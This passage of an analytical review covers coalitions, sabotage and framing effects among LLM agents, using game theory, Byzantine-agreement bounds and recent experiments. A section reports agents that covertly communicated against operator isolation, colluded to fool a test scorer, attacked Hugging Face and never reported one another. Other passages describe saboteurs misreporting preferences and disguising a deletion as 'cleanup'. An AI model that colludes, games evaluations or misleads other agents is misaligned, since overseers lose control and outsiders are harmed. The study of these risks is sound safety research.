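Each of the six agents in the experiment would do best alone, earning between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.19 in any group. The only Nash-stable arrangement is therefore for nobody to cooperate. The advantage of working alone is at least 0.33 for every agent, well above the highest estimate of ε, so even an agent as error-prone as Llama-3 should reliably choose to work alone. Yet under Coalition-of-Thought, the agents formed groups averaging 2.1 members.

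One of the episodes that Guo and colleagues describe as stable shows the contradiction. A GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others because it expected their combined skills to cover the question better, but its payoff under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking each agent whether it would move, so the 73.2% figure is how often all six answered no. It can't mean that the agents found arrangements that were stable by the formula. An agent that gives the same answer each time will pass this test more often, which helps explain why stability rose so closely with consistency. The agents' preference for joining groups may still have been sensible. Groups answered by majority vote, and mixed groups were more accurate than groups built on a single model, so the formula may penalize coordination too heavily.

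The models date from 2024, and none of them had an incentive to misreport its preferences. Guo and colleagues assume truthful answers and leave strategic misreporting to future work. A saboteur could easily pass their test by always saying that it is satisfied with its current coalition.

### Finding coalitions in conversation

Operators often have only agents' messages from which to work out who is cooperating with whom. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Promises aren't binding, and a player can make deals with several others at once. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore represent coalitions as a network of agreements between pairs of players rather than as a hedonic game, which puts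 each player in one group and so can't represent a player promising the same army to two rivals.

Their method first looks for agreements. GPT-4o lists the places that two players mention, and a model from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, predicts each player's move before and after they talk. A large change in the prediction suggests a deal. The method then scores how likely the players are to keep it. For each player, it multiplies the deal's value to that player by the player's estimate of the chance that the other will keep its word. It then multiplies the two players' results to get the overall score, so a deal that only one side has reason to honour scores low.

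The data came from 140 online games between people. In five games that the researchers labelled by hand, the method found 48% of the agreements, and 63% of those it reported were real. GPT-4o alone found about as many (47%), but only 26% of its reports were real. In the remaining games, the method detected 11,008 agreements, and the players made the agreed move in 8,344 (76%) of them. Some of the other 24% were probably false detections rather than broken promises.

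The second stage separated kept deals from broken ones fairly well. Kulkarni and colleagues ranked each deal against alternative moves for the same units. On a scale where 1 means the deal always ranked first, kept deals scored 0.74 and broken ones 0.26. Ranking by strategic value alone didn't separate them, with scores of 0.36 and 0.37. If 0.74 and 0.26 are read as the shares of kept and broken deals that ranked first, a first-place ranking raises the chance that a deal will hold from 76% to about 90%, and any lower ranking reduces it to about 52%. This difference is large enough to decide which deals to watch, but too small to justify accusing a player of planning a betrayal.

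The method also needs access to every private message and a model trained on many earlier games, neither of which is available for agents in a new setting. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that players cannot make deals through any other channel.

### Similar behaviour without a coalition

Agents can look like a group without having joined one. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) report that "tribes" like those in *Lord of the Flies* emerged among agents competing for a limited resource. In each round, three or four agents decided separately whether to request a unit from a system that could supply only one or two. They could see how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, but they couldn't communicate and didn't know that the others were LLMs.

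The tribes are statistical clusters. Mori and Johnson pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and sorted them by behaviour, such as how often they made requests and how long they went without success. They labelled 48.1% of the agents opportunistic, 27.3% aggressive and 24.7% conservative. Most members of a tribe never played in the same run, and no tribe had a joint plan or a payoff to divide. Members of the same tribe had often received similar instructions. Of the agents told to be cautious, 58% ended up in the conservative cluster, and 73% of those told to be optimistic ended up in the opportunistic one.

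A real coalition of four agents sharing two units could have taken turns in pairs and never overloaded the system. Instead, the larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents that each toss a coin. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned alike from the same history and so made requests at the same time. They caution that the comparison between large and small models is not fully controlled, because other settings varied between runs. For an investigator, this means that several agents doing the same harmful thing at once is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Messages between the agents or a division of labour would be much stronger evidence.

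### The OpenAI agents that found each other

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, supplied both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate during a hacking test in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

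Coalition values help explain why the group grew. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so they could expect almost nothing from working honestly and alone. They wanted a general way to fool the program that scored the test, one that all of them could use. Unlike the output in Malinovskiy's example, such a trick doesn't have to be divided, so no member had a selfish reason to keep others out. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding it, an agent would succeed 1% of the time alone, about 39% of the time in a group of 50, and almost always in a group of 700. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached separately.

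In the terms used here, the attack was closer to defection than to sabotage. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In doing so, they harmed an outsider, Hugging Face. A coalition's value excludes such harm, just as a price-fixing cartel's profits exclude its customers' losses. A group can therefore be stable, productive and free of internal saboteurs and still be a serious danger to outsiders.

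Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the theory. A division in the core never gives an agent less than it could get alone, but METR found agents that risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes one that doubted whether giving up its remaining time was worthwhile but did so after the others repeatedly urged it to. Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offered three possible explanations: training that makes models agreeable, the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training that rewards agents for a group's success. Anderson adds that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under other agents' direction was an important cause.

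A simpler explanation for some of the cases may be that the agents had little left to lose. METR notes that agents sometimes took these risks when they believed that the scorer would already disqualify them. This would not explain the sacrifice of an agent that still had a good chance of passing, and i24NEWS doesn't say whether the reluctant agent had such a chance.

A member that would report the group to the operator is a saboteur from the group's point of view. Large groups should be very vulnerable to such members. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so is less than 0.1%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance that none would do so is still only about 50%. Yet Anderson, writing in August 2026, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. One reason may be selection, since he thinks an agent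 was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Another may be that the agents were not independent. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so, and agents that follow one another may all stay silent for the same reason.

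## How many saboteurs a group can withstand

When a group can't identify its saboteurs by comparing reports and can't exclude everyone it suspects, it needs a way of working that succeeds whichever members are saboteurs. The number of saboteurs it can withstand depends largely on whether a saboteur can tell different members different things.

### Different lies to different partners

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A traitor can send any message to anyone, so the word covers both saboteurs and broken machines. For AI agents, the commanding general could be a coordinator that tells the others to merge their code or wait. A solution has to meet two conditions:

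- All honest agents follow the same instruction.
- If the coordinator is honest, they follow the instruction it sent.

Suppose coordinator C tells A to merge, but B claims C told it to wait. Either B is lying or C gave two different instructions, and A can't tell which. A must follow C's instruction if C is honest, so it has to merge whenever C tells it to, whatever B claims. By the same reasoning, B has to wait whenever C tells it to. A dishonest C can therefore make them act differently by telling A to merge and B to wait, and no procedure for three agents can prevent this.

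A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A, B and D tell one another what C told them, and each follows the majority of the three instructions it has heard. If C is honest and D lies, A and B each still hear "merge" twice and "wait" at most once. If C is the traitor and tells only D to wait, all three honest agents hear "merge" twice and "wait" once, so they all merge.

In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 agents to withstand m traitors. If 3m agents were enough, a group of three could withstand one traitor by having each member simulate m agents, but a group of three cannot withstand a traitor. The number of messages needed for one instruction also grows quickly, from 9 among four agents withstanding one traitor to 156 among seven withstanding two and 3,609 among ten withstanding three.

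This bound applies to LLM agents that talk in private, where a saboteur can tell each partner a different story. If agents can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the bound disappears, and honest agents can reach agreement however many saboteurs there are. A and B could show each other C's two signed instructions, conclude that C had lied, and fall back on an agreed default. A public board that nobody can edit should help in a similar way, because everyone reads the same messages.

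If an honest coordinator gives a bad instruction by mistake, the other honest agents will still agree on it and follow it. The proof assumes that honest agents carry out the procedure perfectly, so an LLM agent that accidentally garbles an instruction counts as one of the traitors the group can tolerate.

Adding agents makes a group more resistant to sabotage only if the agents don't all fail together. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of being a traitor. The chance of having more traitors than the group can withstand is 5.2% with four agents, 2.6% with seven and 1.3% with ten. If the agents are copies and a single injected prompt would subvert them all, the chance is 10% however many there are.

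### Colluders and malicious players

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by deviating alone. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern proposed a stronger standard in 2006, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) explains it with small examples. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together. It is t-immune if the agents that keep to their strategies are never worse off when up to t others deviate in any way. It is (k, t)-robust if it is both, so a Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust.

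An equilibrium can fail to withstand collusion. In one of Halpern's games, each player picks 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if all pick 0. If exactly two pick 1, those two earn 2 each and the rest earn nothing. In every other case, nobody earns anything. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, because a player that switches alone earns nothing, but any two players that switch together earn 2 each instead of 1.

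In another bargaining game, no group of any size can gain by colluding, but one malicious agent can ruin the result for everyone else. Each agent earns 2 if they all stay. An agent that leaves earns 1, and those who stay then earn 0. If each of the others leaves independently with probability r, staying in a group of n is worth 2(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ on average, compared with 1 for leaving. An agent should therefore stay in a group of five only if r is below about 16%, and in a group of 50 only if r is below about 1.4%.

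Some games have no robust equilibrium, but a trusted mediator that collects everyone's private information and tells each agent what to do can sometimes create one. Abraham and colleagues worked out when agents can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. The table shows how many agents in total a group needs to replace the mediator and still withstand two colluders and one malicious player.

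| What the agents have | Condition | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish everyone | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| A channel that all agents hear | n > 2k + 2t | 7 |
| Cryptography and verified public keys | n > k + t | 4 |

In the last two cases the agents can only approximate the mediator, so deviating might still bring a very small gain. With no colluders, the first condition becomes n > 3t, the bound for Byzantine generals. Punishment reduces the number of agents needed per colluder from three to two but leaves the number per malicious player at three, because a threat can deter an agent that wants a higher payoff but not one that only wants to do harm.

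### The price of malice

These thresholds show whether a group can avoid harm altogether. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) instead measures how much harm malicious players do to a group whose other members are selfish. It divides the loss in the worst equilibrium with malicious players, and the loss in the worst one without them, by the lowest loss that full cooperation could achieve. The price of malice is the first ratio divided by the second.

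The example is a virus that spreads through a grid of computers, but it could equally be an injected prompt that spreads between agents. Each agent can pay 1 for protection. The attack starts at a random agent and infects every unprotected agent connected to it, and each infected agent loses L. If k of the n agents form a connected cluster of unprotected agents, each agent in that cluster therefore expects to lose L × k/n.

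In one example, a grid has ten columns of 11 agents each, L is 10, and every second column is protected. Each unprotected agent is in a cluster of 11 and expects to lose 10 × 11/110 = 1. Protection also costs 1, so nobody gains by switching. The total cost is 110.

If one agent in a protected column only pretends to be protected, it joins two unprotected columns into a cluster of 23, and the 22 honest agents in it each expect to lose about 2.1. The total cost to honest agents rises from 110 to 133. It rises to 180 with two such agents in neighbouring protected columns, and to 346 with four. The extra harm grows roughly with the square of the number of pretenders, because each new one enlarges a cluster that is already too large.

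The honest agents in this example don't know that any malicious agents exist. Moscibroda and colleagues also consider agents that know how many malicious agents there are, but not where they are, and prepare for the worst case. If they know there is one, the agent in the middle of each unprotected column also buys protection, which splits the column into two clusters of five. A malicious agent that pretends to be protected can rejoin at most two of these clusters. The total cost is then about 87, less than the 110 the group paid without a malicious member.

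Fear helps here because selfish agents ignore how their own protection benefits their neighbours, and so protect themselves too little. Fear makes some of them take precautions they would otherwise skip. In the stag hunt between two suspicious agents, fear did harm because the precaution was an attack. Before warning agents about saboteurs, an operator should therefore ask whether the agents' likely precautions would protect others or harm them.

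The improvement isn't guaranteed even when agents share resources peacefully. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum* (2009) describes earlier work by George Karakostas and Anastasios Viglas on congestion, in which malicious traffic left selfish users better off in some networks and much worse off in others. Changing who is connected to whom may be more dependable than relying on fear. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) shows that a well-designed network can remove the inefficiency that arises when members choose their own protection, even if some members are malicious.

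### A project that needs three of five agents

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents on a similar choice about trust. In its main setting, a stag hunt with a threshold, five agents decide whether to join a project that needs at least three of them. An agent that joins earns 4 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, while an agent that stays out earns 2 either way.

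Suppose an agent expects each of the other four to join with probability q, independently of one another. It needs at least two of them, so joining is worthwhile when

4 × [1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³] ≥ 2.

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least two of the four join, and it reaches one half at q ≈ 0.39. Joining is worth about 1.4 at q = 0.3 and 2.75 at q = 0.5.

A group of five agents can withstand two saboteurs, who can't stop the project if all three honest agents join. Five Byzantine generals without signed messages can withstand only one traitor. The agents can withstand more partly because they all read the same transcript, so a saboteur can't tell them different things.

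The saboteurs may still win by discouraging the others. If two saboteurs speak first and openly stay out, an honest agent that estimates q from what it has seen so far will set it to zero and stay out too. The project then fails, although the three honest agents could have completed it alone.

Liu and colleagues ran the game with seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. All the agents in a group used the same model. They spoke in a fixed order, and each stated its choice with a one-sentence reason. The researchers picked some agents at random, reversed their choices in both the transcript and the outcome, and had the model write a new reason to match. They did not tell the agents how many choices they would reverse.

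If all five agents choose to join, the project can survive two reversed choices, because it needs only three agents, but a third reversal makes it fail. The project should therefore fail once more than 40% of the agents are corrupted. In the experiment, it succeeded 97% of the time with 20% of agents corrupted and 12% of the time with 80% corrupted. Without the reversals, the agents' original choices would have been enough for success 97% and 78% of the time, respectively. Most of the drop in success therefore came directly from the reversals, and much less from honest agents losing trust.

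The honest agents arguably remained too trusting. They earned an average of 1.70 with 60% corrupted and 1.44 with 80% corrupted, when always staying out would have earned them 2. They had little time to learn to stay out, since no game lasted more than four rounds. The prompt also gave them the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, which probably encouraged them to keep joining.

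Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to join if everyone before them had publicly joined than if nobody had. A simple rule, to join when the share of earlier agents that joined is above the game's cutoff, matched 83% of honest agents' choices across all settings, but only 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

Liu and colleagues caution that they ran no five-agent games without corruption, so the experiment lacks a clean baseline. The agents' original choices can't serve as one, because agents made them after seeing other agents' reversed choices. The reversals also changed both the transcript and the outcome, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of misleading messages.

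The messages accurately showed what would happen. If the transcript showed an agent staying out, the game counted it as staying out. No agent promised to join and then stayed away, as a saboteur would if it wanted the others to join and earn nothing. The reversals also turned some refusals into joins, which could rescue a project. Saboteurs that plan could therefore do more harm to a group than these results suggest.

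### Who checks whose work

In most working teams, members have different jobs, so the damage a bad agent does depends on its role. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages.

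| Structure | How agents communicate | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy's advantage to a senior agent that sees several versions of the same answer. In their conclusion, they report larger drops for the hierarchy, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but the ranking is the same. The task mattered as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% in writing code, where a small error can break a program, and by only 4.7% in translation.

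The ranking probably depends on the faulty agent having a junior role. In the hierarchical systems, it was a debater or a solver, never the judge. In two of the other systems, Huang and colleagues found that corrupting the agents that assign work reduced performance more than corrupting the agents that carry it out. A hierarchy with a saboteur at the top might therefore perform worst.

A newer test produced a different ranking, with flat teams far ahead of hierarchical ones. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks to teams built on three recent open-weight models and deleted, delayed, shortened or altered messages between the agents. Flat teams completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The low figures partly reflect strict scoring, since a correct answer could count as a failure if the evidence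 for it had gone missing.

The two studies disagree less than their team labels suggest, because in both, the more resilient team was the one whose final decision-maker had a second source of information. In the newer test, the "hierarchical" team had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had nothing to compare the worker's report with. The "flat" team was a chain with an extra link that carried the worker's original evidence straight to the agent making the final decision.

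Lamport and colleagues also proved that if every message between two honest agents has to pass through traitors, no procedure can guarantee that the two agree, even if the agents sign their messages. A single saboteur in the middle of a chain can therefore prevent agreement, however many honest agents are on either side.

A second communication route helps only if it bypasses the fault. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the worker's final report, the success rate of flat teams was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other teams. When they deleted the earlier request for the evidence, success rates differed by less than one point between structures, because the extra link had no evidence to carry. Using a different model recovered at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat structure recovered 19% to 27%.

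Checking can also make up for a weak structure. In one of Huang and colleagues' linear coding teams, a faulty agent reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector that corrected all messages brought it back to 75.0%. But in all six systems, a code comment claiming that the bug had been fixed could lead the other agents to accept code that was still wrong. The inspector would also be an attractive target, because an agent that can rewrite every message could do more harm than any other.

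The newer test involved only accidental communication faults between honest agents. A saboteur in the worker's role would send the same false evidence down both routes, and the extra link would make it look confirmed. To protect against this, the team needs a second worker that gathers evidence independently, preferably one built on a different model.

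## Payoffs that depend on words

In all the models so far, an agent's payoff depends on what happens, not on the words used to describe it. If an operator renamed "withhold" as "cheat" in the contribute-or-withhold game, the payoffs and predictions would stay the same. Yet people often choose differently when the same options are renamed, and so do LLM agents. Language-based utility allows for this by making a payoff depend on how an action or outcome is described as well as on its consequences.

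### Experiments with people

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews evidence that wording changes how people play games. More people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when experimenters called it "the community game" than when they called it "the Wall Street game". In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money and the other can turn the offer down, leaving both with nothing. Players turned down more offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) compares the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" with "A" and "B". People cooperated more with the moral labels, and they also paid to punish their partners more often.

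Two other experiments in the review change the options instead of the wording, and they also show that outcomes alone don't determine what people prefer. The economist John List gave people $10 and their partners $5, and let the people with $10 pass on up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. When he also let them take $1 from the partner, the peak moved to giving nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Some people who would have given $2.50 in the first version must have preferred to give nothing in the second, even though the payoffs from both choices were the same as before. In the other experiment, some people paid $1 to avoid deciding whether to share.

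A name may also change what people expect from their partner without changing what they want. *Investigating Dishonesty* notes that such framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma vanish when the players move in turn and the second already knows what the first did. In games where only one person makes a choice, there is no partner's move to anticipate, and the evidence is mixed. *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?* cites several studies in which the names of the game and its options did not affect how much people gave away, while Capraro, Halpern and Perc describe others in which morally loaded words did.

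### A bonus for the label

Malinovskiy adds a label term fᵢ(ℓ) to the ordinary payoff. Each agent chooses both a label and an action, but the term depends only on the labels ℓ, not on the actions a. Taken literally, it therefore can't change which action is best for an agent in a single round. Labels can affect the choice of action in a single round only if they are tied to particular actions.

Suppose the task description calls contributing "helping the team", and each agent gets an extra payoff of g from taking an action described that way.

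| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 3 + g, 3 + g | g, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, g | 1, 1 |

If g is below 1, withholding is still the best reply to either choice, and the label changes nothing. If g is above 2, contributing is always the best reply and the dilemma disappears. Between 1 and 2, each agent wants to do the opposite of its partner. There are then two equilibria in which one agent contributes and the other withholds, and a third in which both randomise. If B contributes with probability q, A is indifferent when

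3q + g = 5q + (1 − q), or q = g − 1.

At g = 1.5, for example, each agent contributes half the time.

This approach is weak because an unrestricted label term can fit any behaviour. If an agent contributes when the task is called "helping the team" and withholds when it is called "unpaid maintenance", the analyst can set g at 3 for the first phrase and 0 for the second. If the agent had done the reverse, the analyst could have swapped the numbers. Malinovskiy suggests linking the term to sentiment analysis or to measures of moral preference, but doesn't do so.

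An analyst can test the term by estimating it in one game and using it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the analyst estimates g at 3 from earlier tests, and the temptation payoff then rises from 5 to 7. Contributing is no longer always best, and in the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each contributes two thirds of the time. If such agents still contributed every time, the estimate or the model would be wrong.

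### Payoffs defined on descriptions

In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) define a game in terms of a language, which is the set of statements that could matter to the players. A situation is a maximal consistent set of these statements, meaning that adding any other statement from the language would create a contradiction, so it describes the world as completely as the language allows. Each player's utility function assigns a number to every situation.

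If the language contains only statements about who plays which strategy, the situations are the outcomes of an ordinary game. A player can prefer one state of the world to another only if the language can express the difference between them. Changing the language therefore changes the game, and a richer language allows richer preferences.

Their main example is a marriage proposal. Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. The language has two basic statements, "Bob proposes" and "Alice believes that Bob will propose", and each can be true or false. That gives four situations, with these payoffs for Bob:

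| | Bob proposes | Bob doesn't propose |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice expects it** | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice doesn't expect it** | 1 | 0 |

This game has no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, Alice's beliefs about Bob's strategy have to be correct. If Bob is certain to propose, Alice expects it and he would rather wait. If he is certain not to propose, she doesn't expect it and he would rather propose. Randomising doesn't help, because "Alice believes" here means that she is sure. If Bob proposes with any probability below 1, she doesn't count as expecting it, so proposing earns him 1, waiting earns him 0, and he has no reason to randomise.

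The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Bjorndahl and colleagues imagine players who resent low expectations and want to prove them wrong. In Capraro, Halpern and Perc's version, A loses 6 points by withholding if B is sure that A will withhold, and the same holds for B. The other payoffs are the same as in the contribute-or-withhold game.

Whatever A's strategy is, A has a reason to change it. If A contributes with any positive probability, B can't be sure that A will withhold, so the ordinary payoffs apply and A does better by never contributing. But if A never contributes, B is sure that A will withhold, and withholding then earns A at most 5 − 6 = −1, while contributing would earn at least 0.

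Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore turn to a weaker standard, rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. Unlike an equilibrium, this doesn't require the players' beliefs about each other to be correct. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that a rationalizable strategy always exists if each player's utility depends on a finite list of statements. In the game of resentful players, however, every strategy is rationalizable, because A contributes if it thinks B is sure A will withhold, and withholds if it thinks B expects A to contribute. The theory rules out no behaviour in this game, which is the same weakness that an unrestricted label term has.

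### Psychological games and coarse words

Economists had already studied payoffs that depend on beliefs. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to model emotions such as guilt and disappointment. For instance, a passenger may tip a taxi driver because she would feel guilty about giving less than she thinks he expects. A psychological game is a language-based game whose language can describe only strategies and beliefs, with the beliefs given as exact probabilities.

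Exact probabilities can restore the missing equilibrium. If Alice thinks Bob will propose with probability α, let Bob earn 1 − α by proposing and α by waiting. At α = 0.5 he earns the same either way, so proposing half the time is an equilibrium. For the resentful players, suppose that withholding costs A 6 times the probability that B assigns to it. If each agent contributes with probability q, A is indifferent when

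3q = 1 + 4q − 6(1 − q), or q = 5/7.

Both agents then contribute about 71% of the time. The payoffs at the extremes are unchanged, but replacing all-or-nothing beliefs with graded ones creates an equilibrium with a good deal of cooperation.

All-or-nothing beliefs may still be more realistic, since people often describe chances with words such as "likely" and "negligible". Capraro, Halpern and Perc show how such words can change a decision. Suppose an agent can take $1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.01. Its utilities are 1 for $1 million, 3 for $5 million and −10 for nothing. With exact probabilities, the gamble is worth

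0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.09,

and the agent should take it. Now suppose the agent thinks of these chances as "likely", "unlikely" and "slight", and treats the words as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.025. The gamble is then worth only 0.95, and the agent takes the certain million.

The same agent would prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because it calls both chances "unlikely" and the first prize is larger. Most people make this pair of choices, known as the Allais paradox, and no utility function over money can explain both if people use exact probabilities. Agents that write "low risk" in notes to each other could make the same kind of error, because the phrase could mean 1% or 5%.

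### Measuring the effect of words

A label term has more predictive value if the analyst measures it separately from the choices it is meant to explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did this by asking people how socially appropriate each action was and paying them for guessing the most common answer. In their model, the payoff from an action is the value of the money plus γ times the action's appropriateness, where γ measures how much the person cares about social approval. The ratings come from a separate task, so the analyst can adjust only γ to fit the choices.

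Capraro, Halpern and Perc point out that people have moral motives besides social approval. A vegan may pay $10 for a vegan meal instead of $5 for a steak, even if she knows that most people see nothing wrong with the steak. Other models therefore use each person's own view of what is right, either alone or combined with social approval.

Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, had GPT-4 supply the ratings. They collected 61 sets of instructions for the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. For each set, GPT-4 estimated on a scale from 1 to 7 how positively people in that country would view keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. Calling these scores S₀, S½ and S₁, they measured how strongly the wording favours generosity by

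ΔS = S½ − S₀ if S₁ ≤ S½, and ΔS = (S½ + S₁)/2 − S₀ otherwise.

In one experiment with the standard instructions, keeping everything scored 2.5, giving half scored 5.5 and giving everything scored 4.5. The difference between giving half and keeping everything, ΔS, was therefore 3. With instructions about helping others, the scores were 2, 6 and 5, which raised ΔS to 4.

Across the studies, each extra point of ΔS went with an increase of 0.08 in the rate of generous behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13). If that rate is the share of people who give, one extra point would go with a rise from, say, 50% to 58%. The effect is modest but fairly consistent, and it remained when the researchers changed the prompt in several ways.

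The scores don't capture some effects of wording on people's choices. In one experiment, people gave less when the generous option was to "boost" the other person than when it was to "donate". GPT-4 gave both versions the same scores, 3.25 for keeping the money and 5.75 for giving it away, so ΔS can't explain the difference. GPT-4's training data may also have covered some of these experiments, which would make its ratings less independent of the results. Instructions written after the model's training would give a fairer test.

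### The same game told to LLM agents

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a way to measure how much an LLM agent's choices depend on wording. Two descriptions are payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs under different names. For two such descriptions, the robustness score is

R = 1 − D / log 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 if the model chooses with the same frequencies under both descriptions, and 0 if it never makes the same choice under both.

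They applied it to results from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), in which Lorè and Heydari told three models that a game was either a business meeting or a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. The table shows how often the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and in the "prisoner's delight", where cooperating is best whatever the partner does.

| Model | Dilemma, business | Dilemma, friends | Delight, business | Delight, friends |
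|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

From these rates, GPT-4's robustness in the prisoner's dilemma is about 0.05, while GPT-3.5's is about 0.94. That doesn't make GPT-3.5 the better player, since it usually failed to cooperate even when cooperating was in its own interest. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the rates off published charts instead of running the models themselves, but a gap of 99 percentage points is far too large to be a reading error.

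These models are long obsolete, but *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones in February 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. A native speaker checked each translation, but cooperation still varied with the language. Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages, and Llama 3.1 was the most stable.

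Personas also had a strong effect. When the researchers cast one agent as Adolf Hitler and the other as Mahatma Gandhi, the Hitler agent always betrayed its partner and the Gandhi agent always cooperated. They also told some agents to be selfish and others to be cooperative. These results are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording, because an agent told to be selfish has been told what to value and may be correctly playing a game with different payoffs.

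*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on stories about dangerous uses of AI. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or develop them faster, while a rival state makes the same choice. Across the 490 prisoner's dilemma stories, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average. The rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

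These rates don't show how much the wording of the stories mattered. Comparing them with choices from a bare table of payoffs wouldn't isolate that effect either, because the story and the table may not have the same payoffs. The story about autonomous weapons mentions accidental escalation and moral costs, so a model that gives weight to harm to people has a reason to cooperate that the table leaves out. The models could also have behaved well because they recognised a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning of ten of the 15 models for signs of test recognition, which appeared in 0.34% of samples. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation, although a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

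Other recent work suggests that the effect depends on which kind of wording is changed. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes an experiment by Engel and colleagues in which framing strongly affected LLM agents in a prisoner's dilemma, much as it affects people. By contrast, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found only small and inconsistent effects from describing auction payoffs as gains or losses. Agents underbid by an average of 2.67 with the ordinary description, 2.51 when it stressed gains and 3.44 when it stressed losses. Telling agents how their payoff depended on their bid helped more. Words about friendship or exploitation may matter more than words about gains because they suggest how one ought to treat a partner.

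A saboteur can exploit this by choosing how a request is worded. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues describe research in which honest people became more willing to accept a bribe if it was called a "cooperation act". An agent that wants a colleague to delete a rival's work could call the task "cleanup". One defence is to have the colleague restate a request as a list of its effects, such as which files will disappear and who uses them, before deciding.

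### Preference, misreading or imitation

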